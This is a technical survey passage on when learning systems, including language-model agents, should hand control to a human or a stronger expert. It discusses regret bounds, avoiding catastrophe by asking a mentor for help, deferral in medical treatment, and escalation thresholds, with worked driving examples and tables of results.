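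Language models pass control to a person and back during a task in Li and colleagues' shared maze, but the only people who played its 480 rounds were four of the authors. Whenever a model handed over control on the first turn, it also recommended a direction. The human could ignore the advice, but the situation still differs from that of a driver, who takes the wheel without being told where to steer.

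The human's advantage also came from a shorter route, not greater skill, and the experiment included no penalty for switching control. GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B reached the target in every round. Command A+ reached it in every round when the two routes were equally long, but in 87.5% of rounds when the human's was shorter, so a better starting position for the human didn't guarantee a better result.

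None of these studies tested a learned, step-by-step switching policy on people. The models in the maze followed written instructions rather than learning a switching policy from experience with their partners. Balazadeh and colleagues learned a switching policy, and Straitouri and colleagues trained both a switching policy and the machine, but both teams used simulated humans. The closest case with real users is Electric Elves, but its designers built the model behind its plans, and each plan covered only a single decision.

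## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

In the simulated drives, a collision adds 10 to the cost, the car keeps going, and the next drive starts on a new road. A real collision can end the driving permanently. A learner that must account for this needs something UCRL2-MC does not require, such as a person who can be relied on to drive safely.

### What a square-root guarantee permits

In the earlier example, the optimism of UCRL2-MC keeps the weak driver in control for about 4,730 visits to the same state. She hits another car on one visit in five, which causes about 950 collisions. Raising the penalty for a collision can reduce this number only to about 240. However high the penalty, the most favourable plausible model contains no collisions until the radius falls below 0.4, which takes about 1,180 visits.

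The regret bound allows avoidable collisions to keep happening. If their number equals the square root of the number of drives, there are 100 in the first 10,000 drives and 1,000 in the first million. The average falls from 1% of drives to 0.1%, as the bound requires, while the total keeps growing. Assigning collisions a higher cost doesn't change how many the bound allows, because the theorem rescales all costs so that even the worst step has a cost below 1.

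Restarts leave lasting harm out of the analysis, since a crash can spoil at most the rest of one drive. The original UCRL2 has no restarts, but it assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that without such assumptions, the only way to learn whether an untried action leads to paradise or disaster is to try it. The same is true of an untried driver. If both agents are unknown and the wrong one will wreck the car on the first bend, no switching algorithm can do better than guess which to choose.

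### Multiplying the chances of survival

Their way out is to let the learner ask for help. At each step it sees a situation x and either acts or queries a *mentor*, who shows what he would do, and the learner then does that. The payoff μ_t(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t with action a, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's:

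R = Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, learner's action)

The product makes the goal much stricter than a low average. If the risk at each step is 1/√T, it tends to zero as T grows, but so does the probability of surviving all T steps, which is about e^(−√T). With 10,000 steps, a 1% risk per step makes catastrophe practically certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average per step, to tend to zero as the task gets longer. They also require the share of steps with a query to tend to zero, so that the learner becomes self-sufficient.

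The learner never observes the payoffs, because after a safe step nobody knows how likely a disaster was. It has to rely on *local generalisation*, the assumption that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for some constant λ

| μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′)) | ≤ λ · (distance between x and x′)

### Why asking now and then can fail

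This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner whose share of queries tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

In their proof, a single number between 0 and 1 describes the situation, and that range is divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose the task has a million steps, the learner asks 1,000 times, there are about 31,600 sections and λ is 1. No wrong action has a risk above 1 in 63,000. But the learner knows nothing about at least 97% of the sections and guesses wrong in half of them, so its probability of getting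 through the whole task is about 2%.

### Acting alone near familiar situations

The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of yes-or-no choices. For example, the class of rules "brake if the gap to the next car is below some limit" has a VC dimension of 1, because with two different gaps, no rule brakes for the longer one but not the shorter one. The proof above allows every pattern of choices across its sections, so the VC dimension of its policy class grows with the number of sections.

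Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that works if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. (It also works for arbitrary situations if a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite.) The algorithm combines two ideas:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random steps and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with him. It then picks a policy at random according to the weights, which keeps the number of wrong actions low.
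- Before acting on that policy, it looks for the nearest situation in which the mentor, when asked, took the same action. If even that one is too far away, it asks for help instead. This keeps the risk of each wrong action low.

If one number describes the situation and the task lasts a million steps, "too far" means a distance of more than 0.0001, and the learner spends a tenth of all steps on random queries. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total risk is about 1%. In a longer task it makes more mistakes, but the risk of each one shrinks faster than their number grows. The learner needs the length of the task in advance because a longer task requires a stricter definition of "familiar" from the start.

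When n numbers describe the situation, the added risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps with a query is of order T^(−1/(4n+2)). Again without constants and logarithms, a million steps give:

| Numbers describing the situation | Added risk of catastrophe | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 5 | 28% | 53% |

With five numbers, the bound on the added risk would fall to 1% only after 10²² steps. The bound is therefore informative only for tasks with very simple descriptions, although the real risk may be much lower.

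### Rewards without restarts

A car could avoid catastrophe by never leaving the garage, but it also has to get somewhere. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), extends the method to Markov decision processes in which some states can't be left once entered and nothing restarts. The learner now has to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own when each runs for T steps from the same starting state.

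Under this definition, if the learner crashes at the second step and the mentor would not have, the learner loses reward at every later step, which can add almost T to its regret. So if regret grows more slowly than T, the probability of such an early crash must tend to zero as T grows. With restarts, the number of crashes could keep growing under the same kind of bound, because each crash lost the learner at most the reward from one drive.

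The proof builds on the earlier result. If the learner's added risk of catastrophe is at most r for every payoff function that generalises locally, then its regret in the Markov decision process is at most (T + 1) · r. The learner never observes payoffs, so it behaves the same whatever they are. The proof therefore uses payoffs that track how far the learner's states drift from those the mentor would have reached. By drifting, the learner can lose at most the reward of the T steps, and r tends to zero, so the regret grows more slowly than T.

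For states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of queries are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithms and factors for the complexity of the policy class and the spread of the states. With n = 5 and a million steps, this comes to about 32% of the steps, compared with 3% for n = 1. The theorem assumes that the learner observes the full state, knows the class of policies that contains the mentor's, and can measure exactly how far a state is from earlier ones. The transition probabilities must also generalise locally. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, in part because recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is itself an open problem.

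Most of the difficulty comes from states that never repeat exactly. The simulated car has only 1,875 possible states, so if its driver always did the same thing in the same state, a learner could copy her perfectly after one query per state. Plaut and colleagues cite earlier results on asking for help that also rely on a finite number of states, and the regret in those results grows in proportion to that number.

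### A trusted mentor or two unknown drivers

| | Switching with UCRL2-MC | Learning from a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Human | unknown, may drive badly | the standard to match |
| Machine | unknown, has a fixed policy | starts with no knowledge and learns to copy the human |
| Point of comparison | best switching policy | human acting at every step |
| Limit on human work | costs for control and for switching | share of queries tends to zero |
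| After a disaster | next drive starts afresh | no restart |

UCRL2-MC guarantees that, over enough drives, the semi-autonomous car's average cost approaches that of the best way to switch control between the human and the machine, even if either drives badly. It does not ensure that the car gets through the first year without being destroyed.

Under the mentor guarantee, the car eventually drives about as safely as its owner would, while asking her for help less and less often. The guarantee depends on how well she drives and doesn't account for the software's skill on empty roads. If she would skid on ice, the car may learn to do the same. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

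The mentor also has to be ready at every moment. A query is one step of human control, so an isolated query in the middle of a drive means two handovers. The theory includes no penalty for handovers and assumes that the mentor is as good on the first step as on any other. A driver who needs a few seconds to reorient herself would give her worst answers when unfamiliar surroundings cause the car to query her.

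### When nobody can answer

If no mentor is available, the learner might still be able to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that either follows a policy it already has or abstains, which always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner knows that the policy does well in one familiar situation and that the reward changes only gradually as situations become less like it.

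They prove two limits. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar one is infinite, a learner that acts on the first step regardless of the situation can have infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms do this by trying every option once. But if all situations are far from the familiar one, caution doesn't help either, because the learner has no safe way to find out whether acting would be beneficial. Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region, and only if the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. Its average regret tends to zero when the situations come independently from one fixed distribution.

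A parked car can abstain by not starting, but a car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway has no comparable option because stopping in the lane is dangerous. The decision to abstain, like the decision to call the driver, may therefore have to come well before the danger.

### Handing over before it is too late

Suppose the machine is driving a car toward an icy bend at full speed. The human would brake before the bend and the machine would not. At full speed, the car leaves the road with probability 0.5 if the machine steers through the bend and 0.4 if the human does. At low speed, the probability is 0.05 whoever steers. Leaving the road has a cost of 100, and each step of human control and each switch has a cost of 1.

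| When the human takes over | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Before the bend | 8 |
| In the bend | 42 |
| Never | 50 |

A handover helps only while the human can still prevent damage. Once the car has left the road, she can't put it back, so a handover would only add 2 to the total cost. A rule that waits until the machine gets into trouble would hand over in the bend and save 8, whereas an earlier handover would save 42. A rule that compares only immediate costs would also not hand over before the bend, because nothing goes wrong until then.

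Joshi and colleagues address this problem of timing with Sequential Learning-to-Defer, their method of comparing a handover now with one a step later. Let V_M be the expected reward if the machine acts now and V_H the expected reward if the clinician does, with the deferral policy deciding all later steps in both cases. The method defers to the clinician if

P( V_M < V_H − c ) > τ

where c is the penalty for involving the clinician and τ is a threshold. The probability reflects uncertainty about how the patient will respond. The method draws 200 models that fit past patient records and counts the share in which deferring now is better, working backwards from the last step. If the model were known exactly and c were 0, the rule would be ordinary backward induction with free switching.

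It learns only from records, so it never experiments on a patient, and it fits a separate model for each time step because patients change during treatment. Joshi and colleagues tested it in four settings:

- In an artificial task with eight states and 15 steps, one state has a reward of −5 and the others have a reward of 1. The machine makes its mistakes a few states earlier, where the rewards still look good.
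- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the method chooses insulin doses over 24 hours, while the patient's characteristics gradually change into those of another patient. The clinician is simulated too.
- Two HIV studies use the records of 32,960 patients, followed for 14 years on average. Deferring means changing to a second-line therapy in the first study and to a therapy chosen by clinical collaborators in the second.

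Higher values are better, and none of them includes the penalty c. The last column is for a version of the method that uses only the immediate reward.

| | Machine alone | Expert alone | Sequential Learning-to-Defer | Share of steps deferred | One-step version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | −1.80 | 5.49 | 8.03 | 51% | 5.58 |
| Diabetes | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.93 | 40% | 36.82 |
| HIV, first study | 5.84 | 14.12 | 14.79 | 34% | 9.67 |
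| HIV, second study | 3.29 | 5.63 | 8.75 | 46% | 4.59 |

Looking ahead made a large difference in the artificial task and in the HIV studies, where resistance to a drug can permanently rule out related drugs. It made almost no difference for diabetes, where the effect of a dose shows quickly. The method did better than the expert alone in every setting, although in the first HIV study the difference was about as large as its margin of error. In that study, the method's value fell from 14.79 to 9.31 when it used a single model instead of 200, which means that much of its success there came from allowing for uncertainty about the model.

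The HIV values are weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of patients, because Joshi and colleagues calculated them by simulating treatment in a model estimated from the records. If the model misestimates how much better patients do when therapy changes early rather than late, the values are wrong too, and the method's advantage is supposed to come from that difference.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, for software agents built on language models, a confidence score at the end of a task comes too late because the serious errors happen early.

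Handing over early also has a drawback, because the car may not yet have detected whether there is ice. Suppose it can detect ice only in the bend, and that a dry bend is safe for both drivers. If the probability of ice is p, the expected cost is 3 + 5p for an early handover and 42p for waiting and handing over only if there is ice. The early handover is better when p is above about 8%. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off in general in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, where "defer" means waiting rather than handing over to a person. They prove that if the expected gain from new information is at least as large as the loss from delay, a decision-maker can postpone every choice that will still be available later and consider only the options about to expire. At the icy bend, the option about to expire is a handover that leaves the driver time to brake.

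## How is switching learned when there are too many states to count?

UCRL2-MC learns from repeated visits to the same state, but a state that is an image, a text or a long history rarely occurs twice. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has more than 29,000 digits. If a language model's state includes everything that has happened in the task so far, the state grows at every step and can't recur within the task.

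Since nearly every state would be new, UCRL2-MC would keep choosing agents by their control and switching costs alone, even if the chosen agent had failed in thousands of nearly identical situations.

### Estimates instead of counts

The usual replacement for a table is a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, that estimates the cost-to-go Q(s, d). After each step, the learning algorithm moves the estimate towards

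c_c(d) + c_e(s, a) + min_{d′} [ c_x(d′, d) + Q(s′, d′) ]

This is the cost of the step plus the lowest estimated cost of what follows. Similar images get similar estimates, so experience with one image carries over to others like it. Straitouri and colleagues' method and LICRA both train neural networks to decide who acts, but neither includes the switching cost c_x.

A network keeps no visit counts from which to calculate a confidence radius, so UCRL2-MC's optimism and regret bound don't carry over. The estimates also require data on both agents. Without such data, designers often use the machine's uncertainty about its next action, a signal it produces anyway.

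### An expert the agent has never met

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, study a program, called the novice, that has mastered its training tasks on its own. At test time, the tasks are different and an expert is available. A coordination policy decides at every step whether the novice or the expert acts. The novice has no access to the expert during training, whereas a learner with the mentor guarantees can ask for help from the start.

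The benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), has 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks with instructions in everyday language. All the experts are programs. Each expert step reduces the total reward by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, and the score combines the results for six values of α. At α = 1, a novice that always yields control to the expert gets a total reward of about zero.

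Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods:

| Family | When the expert acts | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | always, never, or on a coin toss | 3 |
| Tuned random rule | with probability p | 1 |
| Confidence | when the novice's action scores show low confidence | 5 |
| Novelty detection | when the input looks unlike the training data | 7 |
| Oracle | as learned on the test tasks with the real expert | 7 |

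The designer has to choose p or a confidence threshold before the expert is available. Danesh and colleagues do this with a rehearsal on the training tasks. The novice stands in for the expert, and a weaker program, trained on only a few of the tasks, takes the novice's place. They then use the candidate rule that does best in rehearsal on the test tasks. The method requires the novice's average score on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak program. They note that rehearsal worked poorly in many of those, so the 19 environments they kept favour the method.

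Apart from the oracle, no method came first in more than three environments. Methods tuned by rehearsal won in 14 environments, and fixed rules won in the other five. The tuned random rule beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Part of the reason may be that YRC-Bench penalizes expert steps but not handovers. A rule that picks the expert with probability p at each step switches control on an average share 2p(1 − p) of steps. At p = 0.5 that is half of all steps, which is too often for a human driver.

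The best methods often scored well below the oracle, especially in the video games and robot tasks. Choosing perfectly among the existing candidate rules would have changed little, except in two games. Replacing the candidates with neural networks trained on the test tasks substantially improved scores in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the existing rules are too simple. However, the networks also had data on the expert and the test tasks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a richer rule from that of better information.

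In 15 environments, the oracle did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal signals. The internal signals of a program that has learned only to act alone may therefore contain little information about when it needs help.

### Passing single steps to a larger language model

In the next two studies, the expert is a stronger language model, not a person. The tabular theory treats both the same way, because it represents every agent by its action probabilities. But a larger model doesn't tire or need time to regain its attention, and its control cost is a published price. Success with such an expert is therefore weak evidence that switching would work with a driver who has to take the wheel at short notice.

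Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, let a small model work through a task and pass single steps to a large one. At each step, the small model writes out its reasoning and then names an action. Its uncertainty is

u = −(1/n) · Σ log p(y_i)

where p(y_i) is the probability it gave to the ith of the n tokens (words or parts of words) in the action. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, u is 0.40. If u exceeds a threshold τ, the large model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the small model's.

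Piatrashyn and colleagues tested this measure, which they call perplexity, on 2,411 steps that another language model had labelled right or wrong. In random pairs of one wrong and one right step, the wrong step had the higher perplexity 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When perplexity was measured on the reasoning instead of the action, the figure was 62%.

To set τ, Piatrashyn and colleagues recorded 100 runs of the small model alone and chose the value that its uncertainty exceeded on an average of five steps per run. In the main household test below, the average was only 3.6 calls to the large model per run. They note that the large model's actions change the later states and therefore the small model's uncertainty.

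They used two kinds of task, each with at most 50 steps per run. ALFWorld describes household chores in text, such as heating an object and putting it away. In MiniGrid, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. These are the success rates with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one:

| | Household chores (400 runs) | Key and door (200 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
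| Random steps passed on | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Uncertain steps passed on | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |
| Calls to the large model, relative to using it alone | 15% | 18% |

On the chores, a few calls to the large model were enough to match its full performance, but random calls gained 8.7 of the 12.5 points. The remaining 3.8 points are not much larger than the sampling error, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report that deferral based on uncertainty beat random deferral in every combination of models and tasks.

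The chores cost $16.25 in total, compared with $9.22 for the small model alone and about $45 for the large one alone. The total is 36% of the large model's cost, despite using only 15% of its calls, because the small model runs on every step and many calls to the large model come late, when it must process a long history.

In failed runs, however, the small model grew more uncertain as it went further wrong, so the large model often took over after the damage was done. Lin and colleagues similarly found that, over runs of up to 50 steps, the confidence agents stated in words did not consistently predict errors better than the step number alone.

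### Escalation as a stopping problem

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a junior model that can hand a task to a senior model while it is still writing its answer. It can't take the task back, so the only decision is when to stop and hand it over. At each token, the junior model's uncertainty is evidence about B, the probability that its finished answer would be right. Because a model can be confidently wrong, the method learns how uncertainty relates to B from earlier answers known to be right or wrong.

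Let q be the probability that the senior model is right, γ the cost of escalating and W the cost of a wrong answer. At the last step, the junior model should escalate if

B < q − γ/W

In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15 and W is 1, so the final threshold is 0.75. Until the last step, the best threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08, because waiting one more token carries a penalty of only 0.002 and brings new evidence. A *myopic* rule, which compares escalating now only with finishing the answer alone, starts with a threshold of 0.83. Since B starts at 0.6, the rule escalates 62% of tasks after a single token.

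The combined cost of computing and wrong answers is about 0.195 per task for the myopic rule, 0.151 for the best policy and 0.153 for a well-chosen constant threshold. A constant threshold can therefore do almost as well as the best policy. Shaikh also proves that the best policy has a threshold at each step, but the proof assumes that the senior model is equally reliable on every task and that the signals are independent given the outcome.

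The simulation also included wrong answers whose signals looked like those of right ones. When these made up 30% of the wrong answers, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of escalated tasks fell too, from 47% to 37%, although the junior model needed more help.

Shaikh tested a constant threshold on 257 programming tasks. The junior model alone solved 62.3% of them, and the senior model alone solved 80.9%. The method escalated 37% of tasks to the senior model, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7% overall. Escalating the same share at random would solve about 69%. The two models together wrote about as many tokens as the junior model did alone, but this count weights all tokens equally, although the senior model has more than four times as many parameters.

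The senior model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior model failed. Escalating those tasks adds cost without improving the result, however uncertain the junior model is.

### What an uncertainty threshold leaves out

The exact rule compares the two agents' costs-to-go. Suppose switching is free and a wrong action adds h to the cost-to-go, whoever takes it. Let e_M and e_H be the probabilities that the machine and the human act wrongly, and k the extra control cost of a human step. The exact rule is then to hand over if

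e_M > e_H + k/h

Shaikh's last-step rule has the same form, with e_H = 1 − q, k = γ and h = W. An uncertainty threshold replaces the right-hand side with a constant. The table shows possible effects of this replacement in four invented situations, with k = 0.2 and a threshold of 20%, assuming that the machine's uncertainty equals its true error probability.

| Situation | e_M | e_H | h | e_H + k/h | Threshold picks | Exact rule picks |
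|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy junction | 30% | 5% | 10 | 7% | human | human |
| Fog | 30% | 40% | 10 | 42% | human | machine |
| Empty road with grass beside it | 30% | 5% | 0.5 | 45% | human | machine |
| Approach to an icy bend | 10% | 2% | 40 | 2.5% | machine | human |

In fog, the machine is unsure but the human is worse, so the handover adds 1.2 to the expected cost. On the empty road, a mistake does too little harm to justify human effort. The largest error is at the icy bend, where keeping the machine in control adds 3.0 because a fairly unlikely mistake has grave consequences later. No other threshold would solve this, since the machine is equally uncertain at the junction, in the fog and on the empty road. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that the decision to intervene in a software agent's run should depend on whether acting differently now would change the outcome, not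 on how likely the run is to fail.

A single threshold also doesn't depend on who currently has control. If the machine's error probability wavers between 19% and 21%, a 20% threshold keeps switching control back and forth. Two thresholds, such as 22% for handing control to the human and 18% for handing it back, would prevent this.

A single threshold comes close to the best policy when e_H + k/h is nearly the same everywhere. This requires an expert who is about equally reliable in all situations, mistakes that do similar harm, and handovers that carry almost no penalty. The uncertainty score also has to rank steps by their true risk. A strong language model helping a weaker one comes closer to meeting these conditions than a human driver who handles some situations badly.

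### A cost for every switch

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty for each handover. Its simulated project runs under either human direction or an autonomous AI, and each error makes further errors more likely for a while. The learned policy takes as input the project's quality, who has control and 40 numbers that summarize past errors. Each number rises by 1 after an error and then fades, some quickly and some slowly. The policy sets how urgently to switch rather than the exact moment.

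These are the average results, where higher is better:

| | AI starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal policy that knows the true risk | −93.26 | −94.23 |
| Learned policy with error history | −93.61 | −94.68 |
| Learned policy without the 40 numbers | −94.95 | −97.22 |
| No switching | −98.13 | −96.03 |

When the AI started in control, the learned policy achieved 93% of the possible improvement over never switching, compared with 75% when the human started. Without the summary of past errors, it did worse than leaving the human in control. This was possible because the learned policy only approximates the best switching policy, which can never do worse than leaving the human in control.

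Raising the penalty for a handover reduced switching. The human then worked less when the AI started and more when the human started, which shows that the current agent kept control longer, as in the traffic example.

Yan and colleagues built their own simulator and assumed in it that human checking makes further errors less likely. Their margins of error also leave out differences between training runs. In real records of AI agents, past errors helped only slightly to predict later ones. Over 9,017 decisions in one set, using past errors raised the average predicted probability of what happened by about 0.4%.

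Other recent work on continuous states calculates when to switch instead of learning it. *Flip-Team* (2026) derives the best takeover rules for known human and machine policies. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the costs-to-go under each agent. It also allows for switching costs that vary with the state and for failed attempts by the human to take control.

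### Guarantees without a table

The theorems of Yan and colleagues bound the error from summarizing the history, but not the error that remains after training the network. Some simpler switching problems have guarantees that don't depend on the number of states.

*Learning When to Stop* covers a machine that copies an expert and may hand over to her once, with no switching cost. Several policies usually fit the recorded demonstrations equally well. The machine follows one of them, uses a few others as checks, and stops as soon as any of these others would act differently. If the policies are deterministic and come from a finite class Π, the share of drives with a stop in the familiar environment is of order √(log|Π| / n), where n is the number of recorded drives in each environment. The extra cost before stopping in the new environment, as a fraction of the highest possible cost of a drive,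 is of the same order.

The number of drives required depends on the number of possible policies, not the number of states. For a policy defined by 1,000 yes-or-no settings, a bound of 5% requires about 280,000 drives in each environment, ignoring constants and further logarithms. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the same bound requires about 9 billion. The method also needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, though not of her actions.

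For policies that choose actions at random, the paper also bounds the *switched regret*, which is how much worse the whole drive goes than if the expert had driven throughout. This includes what happens after the handover, so if the machine hands over control only once the car is skidding, the resulting crash still adds to the regret.

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) presents a method that repeatedly chooses among several fixed controllers. After each step, the method calculates the total loss each controller would have incurred if it had been in charge from the start, and favours those with lower totals. It needs only one running total per controller, however many states there are. A carmaker could calculate these totals for several versions of its software, but not for a human driver, because it can't replay a drive to find out what the human would have done.
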